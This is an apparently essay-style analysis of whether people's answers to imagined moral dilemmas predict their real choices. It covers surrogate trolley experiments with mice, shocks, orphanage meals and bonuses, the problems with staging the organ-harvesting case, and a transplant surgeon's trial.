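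When FeldmanHall and colleagues scanned people during the shock experiment, real and imagined choices both involved brain regions associated with empathy for pain. Imagined choices produced more activity in the hippocampus and other regions that people use to picture scenes, while real ones produced more in the amygdala and anterior cingulate, which are associated with emotion. Yet people reported the same distress in both versions. Camerer and Mobbs (2016) reviewed this kind of research in *Differences in Behavior and Brain Activity during Hypothetical and Real Choices* and concluded that hypothetical tasks often give an incomplete picture of the brain activity behind real choices. But *Congruence of BOLD Response across Intertemporal Choice Conditions* reports no detectable difference between real and imaginary money, in either choices or scans, when people chose between money now and more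 money later.

It is risky to treat activity in the amygdala as proof that emotion explains the mismatch. Kang and Camerer found that when people made real choices about disgusting foods, the amygdala responded most to the foods they bid *least* to avoid. They suggest that people who bid little knew they might have to eat the food, whereas those who bid a lot felt safe. This is plausible, but they call it speculative and say that the opposite result wouldn't have surprised them either. If both results fit the theory, neither is strong evidence for it. A scan also can't show whether someone wrongly predicted her own choice, since her brain may respond differently to a real choice even if she chooses as she imagined.

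### Random mistakes and biased ones

Some of these causes may make predictions less reliable without making them too high or too low on average. For example, if a description doesn't say what the interviewer is like, one woman may imagine a bully and another a shy man, and their mistakes could partly cancel out.

Random mistakes alone can make a group's predictions differ from its behaviour. Suppose a share *p* of people would do something, and a share *e* of them, chosen at random, predict the opposite of what they would do. The share who predict doing it is then *p* + *e*(1 − 2*p*). If 3 percent of students would dance and 31 percent of them mispredict themselves at random, about 32 percent will say they would dance. This is almost exactly what happened in the dancing experiment, so its totals don't prove that people are biased towards predicting courage. The stronger evidence for a bias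 is that films and exercise changed people's predictions.

Random mistakes can move the predicted share towards 50 percent but not past it, because even if everyone guessed by flipping a coin, about half would predict each answer. The predictions about refusing a harassing question, buying daffodils and obeying the experimenter in Milgram's study were all on the opposite side of 50 percent from what people actually did, so something must have pushed the predictions in a particular direction.

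Random error matters more when predicting how individuals will respond. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a 2024 review of research on moral dilemmas, points out that many studies compare a single answer with a single act. Both are unreliable measures of what a person is generally like. If each has a reliability of 0.5, where 1 means no random error, a true correlation of 0.8 will appear as 0.4. This can't explain Armor and Sackett's results, though, because the students took the same test whether or not they had expected to, so their predictions did contain more information when they expected to take it.

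Several of the explanations have the most trouble with the cheating experiment, in which test-takers cheated less than a separate group had predicted they would themselves. People should have predicted too little cheating if they thought themselves better than their peers, fell back on a moral principle when they lacked details, or answered by working out what is right. The result fits better with the idea that predictions leave out emotion, since the test-takers' arousal statistically accounted for their better behaviour. It also fits with the idea that people ignore the situation, if they forgot how awkward it feels to break the rules in someone else's laboratory.

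Both explanations can fit almost any result afterwards unless somebody first says which feeling or pressure will be strongest. An applicant who is asked a harassing question might refuse to answer out of anger or answer out of fear, so we can't predict her response from "emotion" alone. Kang and Camerer's study is better evidence because they had a reason to expect disgust to outweigh the pain of paying.

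In Sherman's experiments, more students agreed to write the essay against visits from the opposite sex than had predicted they would, perhaps because refusing a polite interviewer is awkward. In a further test, researchers could show students a frightening film before asking for their predictions. If fear helps people foresee that awkwardness, more of them should predict that they will agree. If it only makes them less willing to perform in public, their predictions about the essay should stay the same.

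## What happened when trolley-style choices were made real?

Researchers cannot send a trolley towards five people to see what a bystander does, so they have used surrogate tests, in which people make a real choice with milder stakes. In place of workers on a track, these tests have used computer-generated figures, orphans' meals, mice, volunteers wired to a shock machine, and strangers' bonuses.

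Some of these experiments compare what people do in the staged choice with what others imagine they would do. Some also examine whether a person's answers to written cases such as Switch and Footbridge help predict what she does when the harm is real but smaller. The two results can differ. A student who approves of diverting the trolley might wrongly predict that she would not save five mice, yet still be more likely to save them than classmates who disapprove of diverting it.

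### Virtual victims, meals and winnings

In virtual reality, people can carry out the fatal act without hurting anyone. According to *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality*, a review of this research, psychologists who studied violence used to rely on heavy deception, as Milgram did. Ethical rules now generally condemn such deception, and simulation makes it unnecessary. One of the papers most cited in research on virtual dilemmas describes a repeat of Milgram's experiment with a virtual victim. A critic argued that even this version could traumatise participants.

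Indrajeet Patil and colleagues found in 2014 that people made the consequentialist choice more often in virtual trolley-style dilemmas than in written ones, and Kathryn Francis and colleagues reported the same in 2016. Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018) point out in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* that nobody had checked whether the virtual choices differed because they were more lifelike. The findings therefore don't establish that real bystanders would sacrifice the one more often than they expect.

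Responses to the written and simulated versions could have differed for other reasons. Everyone wearing a headset knows that the victims are pictures, and some people have killed many similar figures in video games. An experimenter who puts a lever in front of someone also hints that they should pull it. If people judge in writing whether the act is acceptable, while the simulation records whether they perform it, their responses may differ because the question has changed.

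*Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems* (Colman, Gold and Pulford, 2019) describes an experiment in which the harm was small but real. The researchers had set aside meals for children at an orphanage in Uganda. Five children would lose a meal unless the participant clicked a switch on a screen, in which case one other child would lose a meal instead. Among British participants, 80 percent clicked the switch, while 91 percent predicted they would when the task was hypothetical. Among Chinese participants, 49 percent clicked and 73 percent predicted they would.

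Random mistakes alone can't explain these differences, because both groups' predictions were further from 50 percent than their behaviour was. Something must have made people overestimate how readily they would step in. Perhaps taking a meal from one particular child was harder than they had imagined. The hypothetical answers correctly predicted that British participants would click more often than Chinese ones, but understated the gap, which was 18 percentage points in the answers and 31 in actual behaviour.

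In a later version of the task, the only way to save the five meals was to drag a photograph of the single child into the path of the threat, much as the bystander in Footbridge pushes the man. Significantly fewer people judged dragging the photograph permissible than clicking the switch, but there was no significant difference in how often people did each. Colman and colleagues warn that this doesn't prove people were equally willing to do both. They also found that people's judgements about whether the act was right were related to what they did.

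Making a choice real can also change how people judge it. For *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real* (2014), Gold, Pulford and Colman staged a quiz in which contestants could lose their winnings, and asked people to judge the decision about who should lose. Their judgements differed from those people made about a written version. The same researchers had previously found that written cases about losing a job, income or property produce the usual difference between Switch and Footbridge, so they thought they could use money in place of lives. A reader who says "I would judge that to be wrong" may therefore be mistaken about her own judgement, even if she never has to act.

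Bostyn and Roets, two of the researchers who later used mice, don't think the experiment on meals involved harm in the relevant sense. In *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?* (2019), they object that the children would not have had the extra meals without the experiment, so the orphanage gained no matter what the participant did. The child who missed out was also on another continent and would not miss the meal until weeks later. Taking back part of a gift may feel different from hurting someone in the same room.

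### Five mice or one

Bostyn and colleagues wanted victims who were present and could suffer, so they used mice. They ruled out people because a human volunteer would have to consent to being hurt, and the person on the side track has not consented.

The researchers first had 208 students at Ghent University in Belgium complete an online questionnaire with ten trolley-style dilemmas. For each dilemma, the students rated from 1 to 5 how appropriate it would be to sacrifice the one person, and separately how appropriate it would be to refuse. One or two weeks later, each student was due to visit a laboratory alone. Fifteen did not complete the laboratory session and one withdrew on seeing the equipment, which left 192.

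The laboratory contained two cages with metal floors, both wired to a shock machine. One cage held five mice and the other held one. An experimenter told the student that the five mice would receive a very painful but non-lethal shock when a timer reached zero, unless the student pressed a button to send the shock to the one mouse instead. Because many students know about Milgram, the experimenter added that this was not a test of obedience and that they should do whatever they thought best. The experimenter then waited silently in the background during a 20-second countdown. When it ended, none of the mice received a shock.

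Another 83 students from the same pool only read about the cages, the timer and the button, and answered the question "Would you press the button?" Sixty-six percent said yes, while 84 percent of the students who stood in front of the cages pressed it.

This mismatch runs in the opposite direction to the one with the meals:

| Choice | Imagined acting | Acted | Could random mistakes alone explain it? |
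|---|---|---|---|
| Send the shock to one mouse | 66% | 84% | Yes |
| Take one child's meal (British participants) | 91% | 80% | No |
| Take one child's meal (Chinese participants) | 73% | 49% | No |

If 26 percent of students mispredicted themselves at random, 66 percent would say they would press the button in a group where 84 percent actually would. The totals therefore don't prove that people are biased towards imagining that they will hold back. Bostyn and colleagues offer two explanations that do involve a bias: people may misjudge their own inclinations because they have no experience of such choices, or they may answer a questionnaire in the way that makes them look trustworthy. The experiment can't distinguish between these.

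A student who suspected that the shocks were fake faced an easier choice than the one in the description. Afterwards, the researchers asked the students how sure they had been, from 0 to 100 percent, that no shock would come. The average was 55 percent, and twelve students said 100. Hindsight may have raised these answers, because the students gave them in a debriefing in which they also learned that the mice were safe. Most had also found the decision very uncomfortable, with an average rating of 5.3 on a seven-point scale. Leaving out the twelve students who said 100 made no difference to the main results.

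The researchers then tested whether each student's answers to the ten written dilemmas predicted that student's choice about the mice. They reported an odds ratio, the factor by which the odds of pressing the button change with each additional point on the approval scale. A ratio of 1 means no relation. The ratio was 2.14 among students who imagined the mice, so those who approved of sacrifice in the written cases were clearly more likely to say they would press. It was 1.35 among students who faced the mice, which was not statistically distinguishable from 1. The researchers concluded that such dilemmas have "little predictive value for actual behavior".

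The comparison was not quite even, because the students who imagined the mice answered that question directly after the ten dilemmas, whereas the others faced the real choice a week or two later. People are probably more consistent within one sitting than across weeks, even when every question is hypothetical. The real choice was also hard to predict from any measure because only about 31 of the 192 students did not press the button.

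Students' answers to the written dilemmas did predict how they felt about the real choice. Those who had approved more strongly of sacrifice doubted their decision less and found it less uncomfortable. If they pressed the button, they also pressed it sooner, by about 1.4 seconds for each point on the scale. A student's written answers may therefore have predicted fairly well how torn she would be, even if they did little to predict what she would do.

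Several personality measures, by contrast, were related to the written answers but not to the real choice. Students who scored higher on psychopathy rated sacrifice somewhat higher, as did those who enjoy demanding thinking, while those who reported more concern for others rated it slightly lower. Earlier researchers had worried that people who approve of sacrifice in such cases simply mind less about hurting someone. Bostyn and colleagues think this doesn't describe the students who pressed the button. More people pressed it than imagined doing so, and people are unlikely to feel more sympathy for an imaginary mouse than for a real one. But the students who imagined the mice never completed the personality measures, so we can't tell whether the measures would have predicted an imagined press any better.

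The results also seemed to conflict with the best-known theory of how people answer trolley cases, developed by the American psychologist Joshua Greene. According to this dual-process theory, a slow, calculating process leads people to favour saving the greater number, while a quick emotional reaction leads them to oppose harming someone. People facing live animals should therefore feel more emotion than people reading about them and refuse more often, but they refused less often. However, emotion could also lead people to act, since anyone who recoils from hurting one mouse can also see five others about to be shocked.

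### The dispute over the mice

In 2019 the journal that had published the experiment printed four critical commentaries, and Bostyn and Roets replied to all of them. Evans and Brandt pointed out that finding a significant relation in one group but not in another doesn't show that the groups differ. When they combined the data and tested the difference between the odds ratios, it was not significant.

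Bostyn and Roets accepted the point but thought the test was too weak to settle anything, as it had less than a 50 percent chance of detecting a medium-sized difference. They compared the analysis to that of a drug company that finds no effect in a large trial, then adds a few patients who had radiotherapy and reports that treatment works overall. They still considered the real choice on its own good evidence of no relation, because they had at least a 97 percent chance of detecting one as strong as that in the imagined version. That seems optimistic, because their published result is compatible with an odds ratio between about 0.7 and 2.7 for the real choice, a range that includes 2.14.

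Plunkett and Greene (2019), in *Overlooked Evidence and a Misunderstanding of What Trolley Dilemmas Do Best*, rescored the students' answers by subtracting each student's rating of refusing from her rating of sacrificing, because choosing between the mice meant comparing two options. The odds ratio for the real choice was then 1.56, and chance alone would produce a relation at least this strong, in either direction, 7.7 percent of the time. They considered this weak evidence that the dilemmas do predict behaviour. Bostyn and Roets answered that subtracting the ratings throws away information, because a student who finds both options appropriate gets the same score as one who finds neither appropriate. The reanalysis was also done after everyone had seen the data. Still, the result changes so much with the scoring that it is poor support for either no relation or a strong one.

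Colman and colleagues' more basic objection was that the ten dilemmas asked students to judge whether an act was appropriate, while the button recorded what they did. A mismatch between the two doesn't have to mean that a student mispredicted anything. She may think it appropriate to divert a shock and still be unable to do it, or press the button while thinking it wrong. To find out whether judgments change when a case becomes real, the experimenters would have had to ask students in both groups whether pressing was right.

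What people judge acceptable can differ from what they say they would do, even when both questions are hypothetical. In the study mentioned earlier that distinguished "Is it acceptable to…" from "Would you do…", Tassy and colleagues found that people's closeness to the victim affected what they said they would do more than what they said was acceptable. Someone may say that sacrificing her brother to save five strangers would be as acceptable as sacrificing anybody else, but that she wouldn't do it. Tassy and colleagues suggest that judging and choosing depend on partly separate mental processes. Colman and colleagues think a simpler explanation is possible, namely that people deciding what to do consider other things besides what is permissible.

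The complaint also reveals a gap in the mouse experiment, which did not test whether a student who says "I would press it" is more likely to press the button than one who says "I wouldn't". One group of students predicted whether they would press it, and a different group faced the mice without having made a prediction. Self-predictions and behavior could therefore be compared only between groups, and they did not match. For individuals, the experiment measured only how well their verdicts about other cases predicted what they did.

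Białek, Turpin and Fugelsang questioned whether it matters if the dilemmas predict behaviour. They argued that few people ever have to make such choices but nearly everyone judges those who do, and that answers to hypothetical cases help explain these judgements. Bostyn and Roets agreed, but thought such choices were more common, counting every white lie as one because it does a wrong for the sake of a greater good.

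Plunkett and Greene compared the dilemmas to the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. Researchers use the illusion to learn how everyone's vision works, and nobody objects that it can't identify people who need glasses. Similarly, they say, the contrast between Switch and Footbridge would be interesting even if everybody gave the same pair of answers. They do expect an indirect connection with real life. For instance, people with certain kinds of brain damage have moral difficulties in daily life and also approve more often of pushing the man.

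This defence works for research on how people form verdicts. It doesn't help someone who wants to know what she would do, because even if two processes compete in everybody's mind, she may not be able to tell which would determine her choice.

The critics also disagreed with the researchers about deception. Colman and colleagues cite evidence that people who have been deceived in one experiment stay suspicious for months, and experimental economists have banned the practice since the 1990s. They wondered whether the students had really believed the mice would be shocked. Bostyn and Roets replied that a student's belief at the moment of choosing is what matters, and that delivering the shock afterwards wouldn't have changed it. This is right about a single student, but a laboratory that always does what it announces may earn a reputation that makes later students more likely to believe it.

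### Shocks for volunteers

In later experiments, Bostyn and a new group of colleagues gave people real shocks. *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* (Bostyn, Gouwy and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies with 794 participants. Bostyn describes the procedure in an essay for the magazine Psyche, *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*. Participants first answered written dilemmas, including a trolley case and one about a general who could bomb a terrorist hideout knowing that the bombs would also hit a kindergarten. Two weeks later, they entered a room where three people sat with electrodes on their wrists. Two of them were about to receive a painful but safe shock. The participant could let that happen, or walk up to the third person, look them in the eye, and press a button on their shoulder to redirect the shock to them.

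The people in the chairs were working with the researchers, and the shocks really hurt them. This removes much of the doubt about the mice, at least for the second round, by which time participants had watched somebody being shocked. But the people in the chairs had agreed to be there, a difficulty that Bostyn's own earlier paper had identified. A participant who assumed this could think that the third person, unlike the man on the footbridge or the young man in Transplant, had accepted the risk.

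*Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* reports that answers to the written dilemmas "moderately" predicted the real choices, but in the essay Bostyn calls the connection "only very modest". This experiment found a relation with four times as many people as the mouse experiment. The earlier study may have missed a weak relation, or people may treat other humans more consistently than they treat mice.

In the first study, some participants had to act close up and others could act from a distance. This made no significant difference to what they chose, and neither did the gender of the people in the chairs, which the researchers varied in the second study. One might have expected distance to matter, since it is one of the differences between Footbridge and Switch. The experiment on meals had also found a difference in verdicts without a clear difference in behaviour. But acting close up in this study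 meant touching someone's shoulder, which is very different from pushing him to his death.

After the first round of shocks, participants faced the same choice about the same three people again. About a third switched (35 percent, according to *Beyond Hypotheticals*, an earlier version of the paper). Most of those who switched wanted to share out the pain fairly. One said they had deliberately done the opposite of their first choice.

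Bostyn's essay says that people's first choice "told us nothing" about their second. Two thirds of people chose the same way twice, and whether that fits the claim depends on how popular each option was. Suppose 79 percent of people choose to shock the single person in each round, and their second choice is unrelated to their first. Then about 33 percent will switch by chance (0.79 × 0.21, counted once for each direction). If the options were equally popular, half would switch by chance, and a third switching would be a sign of some consistency. The proportion who switched is therefore not enough to show whether people were predictable.

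Switching also doesn't show that a person had no settled view. By the second round, somebody had already suffered, and a person who cares about fairness has a good reason to take that into account. Like the teacher who would say no to the operation but yes if one of the five were her son, she gives different answers because the cases differ. She might not predict that the difference would matter to her, since few people who read about a trolley think about who was harmed in an earlier round.

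### Calling a choice "utilitarian"

Researchers often call the consequentialist choice "utilitarian" and doing nothing "deontological", meaning that the person follows a rule against harming people. These labels describe reasons, but the experiments mostly record only what people did. Quinlan and Cohen (2025), in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, argue that inferring these reasons from choices relies on many untested assumptions. They are criticizing the dual-process theory, and the shock experiments contain examples of the problem they describe.

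The labels "utilitarian" and "deontologist" cover only two kinds of reasoning. Some participants in the human experiment talked about causing the least pain or about never harming anyone. Others said that fate had decided who sat where, and that they didn't want to be responsible for choosing the victim. Someone who switches in the second round because it is the other side's turn isn't weighing harms or duties in the usual way, but a researcher who looks only at whether she pressed the button will count her as a utilitarian in one round and a deontologist in the other.

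The labels are also accurate only if each kind of reasoning always leads to the same choice. One participant thought the single person was already unlucky to be sitting alone, whereas the two had each other. Someone who believes pain is easier to bear in company might expect less distress overall if the pair took the shocks. They would be choosing on the basis of consequences, but the standard label for that choice describes people who ignore consequences.

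Finally, people must carry out their reasoning without mistakes. In the mouse experiment, a student had 20 seconds to act. If she wanted to save the five but froze, or was still deciding when time ran out, she counted as having made a deontological decision. Quinlan and Cohen give the example of a group that splits evenly between acting and doing nothing. This is usually taken to mean that half the group reasoned in each way, but the same split would appear if everyone chose at random whether to press.

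This affects attempts to predict individuals' real choices from their written ones, but not the comparison between 66 and 84 percent, which only requires counting how many students said they would press a button and how many did. Suppose a person approves of diverting the trolley because it saves lives, and later lets two people receive a shock because they can comfort each other. Her choices look inconsistent when scored, although she applied the same principle both times. Scoring errors of this kind, rather than people's ignorance of themselves, may explain part of the weak relation between written and real choices.

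### Bonuses on the track

The American economist David Dickinson's experiment in *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas* (2026) included choices that are easier to interpret. Online participants saw pictures of a trolley heading for bags that each stood for another participant's one-dollar bonus. They could do nothing, or pull a lever to send the trolley down a side track, where it might destroy other bags. There were 15 versions, with up to five bags on each track. Dickinson then drew groups of participants and a version at random, and one member's choice in that version decided which of the others got their bonuses. The person choosing always kept a dollar.

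In some versions the side track was empty, so pulling the lever saved people's bonuses without destroying anyone else's, and leaving it alone protected no one. In other versions, pulling the lever would destroy more bonuses than it saved. These choices help distinguish people who want to reduce losses from those who are careless, spiteful or reluctant to touch the lever.

Four to five years earlier, all 301 participants had answered written trolley cases about deaths. This is an unusually long gap for a test of whether such answers predict anything, and it makes it unlikely that anyone chose just to match their earlier answers. Participants who had chosen the option with the fewest deaths in all the relevant written cases were 13 percentage points more likely to save as many bonuses as possible every time, after controlling for age, sex and several other characteristics. This result is unlikely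 to be due to chance.

The relation was weaker in the versions that most resemble Switch, where some bonuses would be lost whatever the person did. The difference in those versions was 7 points, which could fairly easily have been due to chance. About 87 percent of all participants saved as many bonuses as possible in every one of these versions, so predicting that choice for everyone, regardless of their earlier answers, would rarely have been wrong.

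Participants who had let more people die through inaction in the written cases were 18 percentage points more likely to let bonuses go to waste by doing nothing. But only about 14 of the 301 participants ever let bonuses go to waste this way, so the result depends on very few people. Answers to the written cases did not reliably predict who would pull the lever when it did no good.

As in the mouse experiment, the personality measures were less useful than one might expect from research on written cases. Dickinson had predicted that people who scored high on psychopathy, sadism and similar traits would do more gratuitous harm, but they didn't. A test of six puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong was more useful. People who solved more of them made fewer harmful choices and more consistently chose the option that saved the most bonuses. Perhaps some of the apparently immoral choices were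 careless, which would fit Quinlan and Cohen's point about mistakes.

The stakes were tiny, and as with the Ugandan meals, nobody would have had the money without the experiment. But someone's attitude to killing one person to save five is unlikely to be closely related to how she treats strangers' money, so finding a relation that lasted for over four years suggests that the written answers reflect something fairly stable about people.

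Together, the surrogate tests suggest a weak relation between written answers and real choices more than they suggest none. The estimates from the mice, the human shocks and the bonuses are all in the same direction, although the one from the mice could easily be chance. Dickinson, who also cites a 2025 replication of the mouse experiment by Bostyn's group, describes results from that line of research as mixed. A weak relation can be useful for comparing large groups, but it gives an individual little reason to be confident about what she would do.

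The tests don't support any general rule about whether people sacrifice the one more or less often than they imagine. They did so more often with the mice and in virtual reality, and less often with the meals. In the earlier experiment, where people chose between keeping money and sparing someone a shock, they caused more harm than others had imagined causing, but they profited from it. Someone who wants to correct her own prediction about Switch can't tell from these results whether to revise it up or down.

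Researchers could repeat the experiment with human volunteers, but describe the three chairs and the button to some participants before the two-week wait and ask what they would do. If those who said they would press the button did so much more often than those who said they wouldn't, self-predictions would be more accurate than the written dilemmas have suggested. Comparing these participants with the ones who weren't asked would show whether the question itself had changed anyone's choice.

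## Can the organ-harvesting case be tested at all?

Psychologists have found milder versions of Switch and Footbridge in which people can really act. Transplant is much harder to stage. To check whether a surgeon who says "I would say no" is right about herself, a researcher would have to put her in charge of five dying patients and a healthy man who refuses to give up his organs. She would have to be able to perform the operations, believe the patients were real, and accept everything Thomson stipulates about them, and the researcher would have to arrange all this without letting anyone die.

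### Consent and belief

The ban on killing people doesn't by itself rule out the experiment. The researcher wants to know what the surgeon decides, so he could stop her before the first incision, just as Bostyn and colleagues ended their experiment before any mouse received a shock. But he would then have to use either a real harm much milder than death or a pretended death.

An experiment that does real harm to people needs their consent, which is why Bostyn's team used mice. Consent would be an even bigger problem in testing Transplant, because the young man in that case refuses. Suppose a volunteer agrees to lose a pint of blood if the surgeon decides to take it. The surgeon might take it without hesitation, but we would learn little from that about what she would do to someone who had refused.

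Pretended harm avoids this problem, since an actor can agree to play a man who refuses, but the surgeon has to believe him. Even the students who faced the mice had doubts, though they could see a real shock machine. (Even among the twelve who said they had been certain the shock was fake, only four reported no discomfort.) The surgeon in Transplant would be harder to convince, because surgeons know that committees review experiments. If she knows she is in a study, she can be confident that no committee has approved a killing, so the more serious the choice looks, the more reason she has to think it is fake.

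A researcher could hide the study from the surgeon. He would need to fake five patients, their records and their relatives inside a working hospital, then have someone suggest killing another patient for organs. A surgeon who believed all this would probably call the police. One who prepared to operate would learn that she had been ready to kill a patient, and it is hard to imagine an ethics committee letting researchers do that to her.

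There are also few surgeons to test. Fox News reported in 2009 that new national rules on organ donation applied to 257 American transplant hospitals. If one surgeon in a thousand would operate, a researcher who staged the case once in each hospital would have only about a 23 percent chance of seeing anyone do it (1 − 0.999²⁵⁷), and surgeons at the later hospitals would have heard about the earlier tests. If every surgeon refused, the researcher also couldn't tell whether those who had been sure they would refuse knew themselves better than those who had been unsure. People who aren't surgeons are easier to find, but they can't operate, and it is unclear which of their traits they would keep if they could.

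### Conditions that no surgeon could accept

Even a perfect deception would leave out the case's stipulations. The version of Transplant in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stipulates that the five will emerge healthy, that the source of the organs will stay secret, that nobody will catch or punish the doctor, and that the doctor knows all this is very probable.

An author can simply stipulate these things, but a researcher would have to convince a surgeon of them, and her experience is evidence against every one. She knows that transplants can fail, and that she would need the help of nurses and anaesthetists, any of whom could report her. She would also know of other treatments for kidney failure. Wilkinson and Savulescu (2012), in *Should We Allow Organ Donation Euthanasia?*, mention that many patients stay on long-term dialysis, in which a machine filters the blood, because no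 suitable kidney is available. A living relative can also give a kidney, so the two of Thomson's five patients who need kidneys might not need the young man's.

The Australian economist John Quiggin described a less obvious alternative in *Counterintuitive intuitions* (2006), a post on the blog Crooked Timber. The five patients could agree to draw lots, and the loser, who was going to die anyway, would give his healthy organs to the other four. Each patient would then have a four-in-five chance of living instead of facing certain death. The healthy man would also live, so five people would survive, as many as if the surgeon had killed him, and nobody would die against his will.

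This works in the version Quiggin was discussing, where each patient seems to need a different organ. It works less well for Thomson's patients, two of whom need a lung, two a kidney and one a heart. If the heart patient loses the draw, his lungs and kidneys can save the other four. But if a lung patient loses, he presumably has no healthy lung to give, so the other lung patient dies too. The same goes for the kidney patients. Counting the young man, a fair draw would save five people one time in five and four otherwise, an average of 4.2. Five would be sure to survive only if the heart patient volunteered, but that would be a much greater sacrifice than joining a lottery.

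One reader of the post, marcel, suspected that the healthy man's tissue could match each of the five without their tissue matching one another's. Another, cd, pointed out that utilitarians count happiness rather than lives, so an author could restore the conflict by making the healthy man lonely and miserable. Quiggin had already conceded that an author can always add an assumption to rule out the lottery, but he argued that the case then rests on so many strange assumptions that people's reactions to it are unlikely to be reliable. He suggested that we know it would be a very bad idea to let doctors kill people for their organs, and that no stipulation will change this belief.

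If he is right, a reader who is told that nobody will ever find out may still answer as though somebody might. The surgeon's answer could also differ from the reader's because, with five patients in front of her, she would look for alternatives. She would ring other hospitals, ask about dialysis, and perhaps raise the idea of a lottery. She might refuse to kill the young man because there were still things to try, whereas the reader refuses even though, by stipulation, there is nothing left to try. A researcher would record a correct prediction because both say no, even though they have answered different questions.

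Philosophers reply that stipulations are meant to isolate one moral question. In the discussion under the post, Harry Brighouse wrote that such cases help us find out which general principles we believe, not what to do in those circumstances, and that the "you just know" conditions keep stray thoughts out. Michael Otsuka compared the cases to controlled experiments, in which one test may show that a principle gives the wrong result and a separate test is needed to show why. On this view, the lottery is a distraction from the question of whether a doctor may kill one person to save five, so an author is entitled to rule it out.

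The dispute continued in the comments on a later post by Quiggin, *Moral philosophy, casuistry and the ethics of organ donation* (2010). One reader, Billikin, compared extreme cases to the rare inputs that a good computer program has to handle, and thought it important to test our ideas on imagined cases when real tests would be dangerous. Another, dsquared, objected that our moral reactions developed in a world where people are rarely certain of anything. An author who stipulates certainty may therefore remove a detail that would have decided the case.

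Brighouse and Otsuka's reply seems right for someone who wants to judge a principle, provided that people really accept the stipulations, but it doesn't help someone predict her own response. Each stipulation isolates the moral question further, but also makes the situation less like any she could be in.

### Choosing a stand-in

A researcher who gives up on staging Transplant can substitute a milder choice, but must decide which features of the case it has to share. Bostyn and colleagues thought that mice could stand in for people because the moral conflict is the same whoever the victims are. They cited research suggesting that people treat animals much as they treat human outsiders, and found that students' empathy for animals made no difference to the main results. Yet they ruled out willing human victims, so in their judgement the victim's consent mattered much more than whether the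 victim was a mouse or a person.

The researchers had no observations of people deciding whether to kill a patient, so they had to make this judgement by thinking about cases and deciding which differences were important. This is circular, because the experiment was supposed to show how far to trust people's responses to imagined cases, but its designers had to trust some of their own responses to choose it.

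Experiments can remove part of the circularity. A researcher could offer people the same choice about the same mild shock, with mice as the victims for some and human volunteers for others. If both groups chose alike, we would have some reason to think the kind of victim matters less than we supposed. But it could still matter a great deal when the harm is death. For example, many people who would hate to shock a mouse will put down poison if they find one in the kitchen.

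Researchers who test drugs on animals have a similar problem, but they eventually give some of the drugs to people and find out how well the animal results predicted the human ones. Nobody will be able to check a stand-in for Transplant this way.

### What a trend could show

The best available evidence would probably be a steady trend in the gap between imagined and actual responses as the stakes rise. A researcher could look for one by raising the stakes in steps, keeping everything else the same, and comparing the two responses at each step. If people overestimated their willingness to act by about ten percentage points at every step, it would be reasonable to expect a similar error slightly beyond the highest one. If the error grew with the stakes, people should be even less confident in their predictions about the gravest cases.

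Earlier experiments don't provide such a trend. The experiments with mice, meals, shocks and bonuses differed in much more than how serious the harm was, so ranking them by severity would be misleading. The mouse experiment used a single level of shock. Dickinson varied how many bonuses the trolley might destroy, but each was worth a dollar.

Even a perfectly regular trend would be hard to extend from losing money to killing. Suppose 90 percent of people would make one stranger lose £1 to spare five others the same loss, 80 percent would if each loss were £10, and 70 percent would if it were £100. The share falls by ten points each time the loss grows tenfold. To predict how many would kill one person to save five, we have to decide what sum is as bad as death. If it is £1 million, the trend gives 30 percent, and if it is £10 million, 20 percent. If people regard killing as a different kind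 of act from taking money, the trend could hold up to the largest sum tested and then drop to almost nothing. We would again have to rely on our judgement about an imagined case to choose between these predictions.

There is good reason to expect such a drop. Killing is permanent and illegal, and nobody can compensate the victim. Research committees do not allow studies that cause serious harm, so researchers can collect data only on harms that participants could reasonably consider tolerable.

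It is easier to study how the number of people saved affects the choice. *How Far Does the Five-Organ Hypothetical Get Us?* says a doctor would be wrong to cut up one man to save five. Its author, an economist, adds that he might change his mind if the ratio were higher, and that most people do, but he offers no data. A researcher could at least test whether people's behaviour changes as they expect when one bonus is weighed against fifty others instead of five. If people were wrong about how much the numbers would influence them, they would have less reason to trust a prediction like "I would do it for a thousand".

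### A surgeon on trial

Real events can involve risks of death that no committee would approve. *Cutting It Close* (Baporia, 2009) describes the case of Ruben Navarro, a 25-year-old man with a degenerative disease who had a cardiac arrest in early 2006 and fell into a coma. At a hospital in San Luis Obispo, California, his mother agreed that surgeons could take his kidneys and liver once doctors had disconnected his respirator and he had died. The organs usually become unsuitable for transplant if the heart keeps beating for more than about an hour after the respirator is disconnected. Navarro lived for another eight hours, and nobody took his organs. Prosecutors accused Hootan Roozrokh, the lead transplant surgeon, of giving him large doses of morphine and an anti-anxiety drug to hasten his death.

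Roozrokh's lawyer argued that the drugs were meant to spare Navarro pain and had not harmed him. According to witnesses, Navarro received no more than 200 milligrams of morphine in just over an hour. A nurse who testified had seen dying cancer patients get as much as 1,200 in an hour. The hospital had never handled this kind of donation and had no protocol for it. The judge dismissed two of the three charges, and in December 2008 a jury acquitted Roozrokh of the third, abusing a dependent adult.

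Navarro was already dying, and his mother had consented to the donation, so the case differs greatly from Transplant. It also depended on what Roozrokh had been trying to do. In a hypothetical case we are told what the surgeon intends, but the jurors had to work it out from witnesses who disagreed even about how many doses Navarro had received. One nurse admitted that her memory was not precisely accurate.

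Voorhoeve (2009), in *Conversations on Ethics*, turned the accusation into a thought experiment by adding details the real case lacked. He expects many of us to judge that hastening such a patient's death is wrong even if we were certain that we could do it secretly and successfully. In a further version, the reader's daughter needs one of the organs, and the reader can slip into the patient's room and increase his dose of sedatives. These versions pose clearer moral questions, but the trial can't help readers predict their own responses to them, because the surgeon denied doing anything of the kind and was acquitted.

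We can learn more from the trial about what can happen when somebody objects. Jennifer Wiley, an operating room nurse, testified that she had raised questions about the drugs. She said she was also told that it wasn't a big deal for the transplant team to stay in the room, and "After that, I was ignored." By her account, speaking up made no difference, whereas people who imagine saying no in Transplant probably picture a refusal that settles the matter. The criminal investigation began later, with an anonymous complaint.

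The law also separates roles that Thomson's surgeon combines, since she is responsible for the five patients and has access to the sixth. Fox News reported that California bars transplant teams from taking part in the care of a prospective donor, and that the prosecution led to national rules for donations after cardiac death. A surgeon who follows such rules should never be in a position to make the decision in Transplant.

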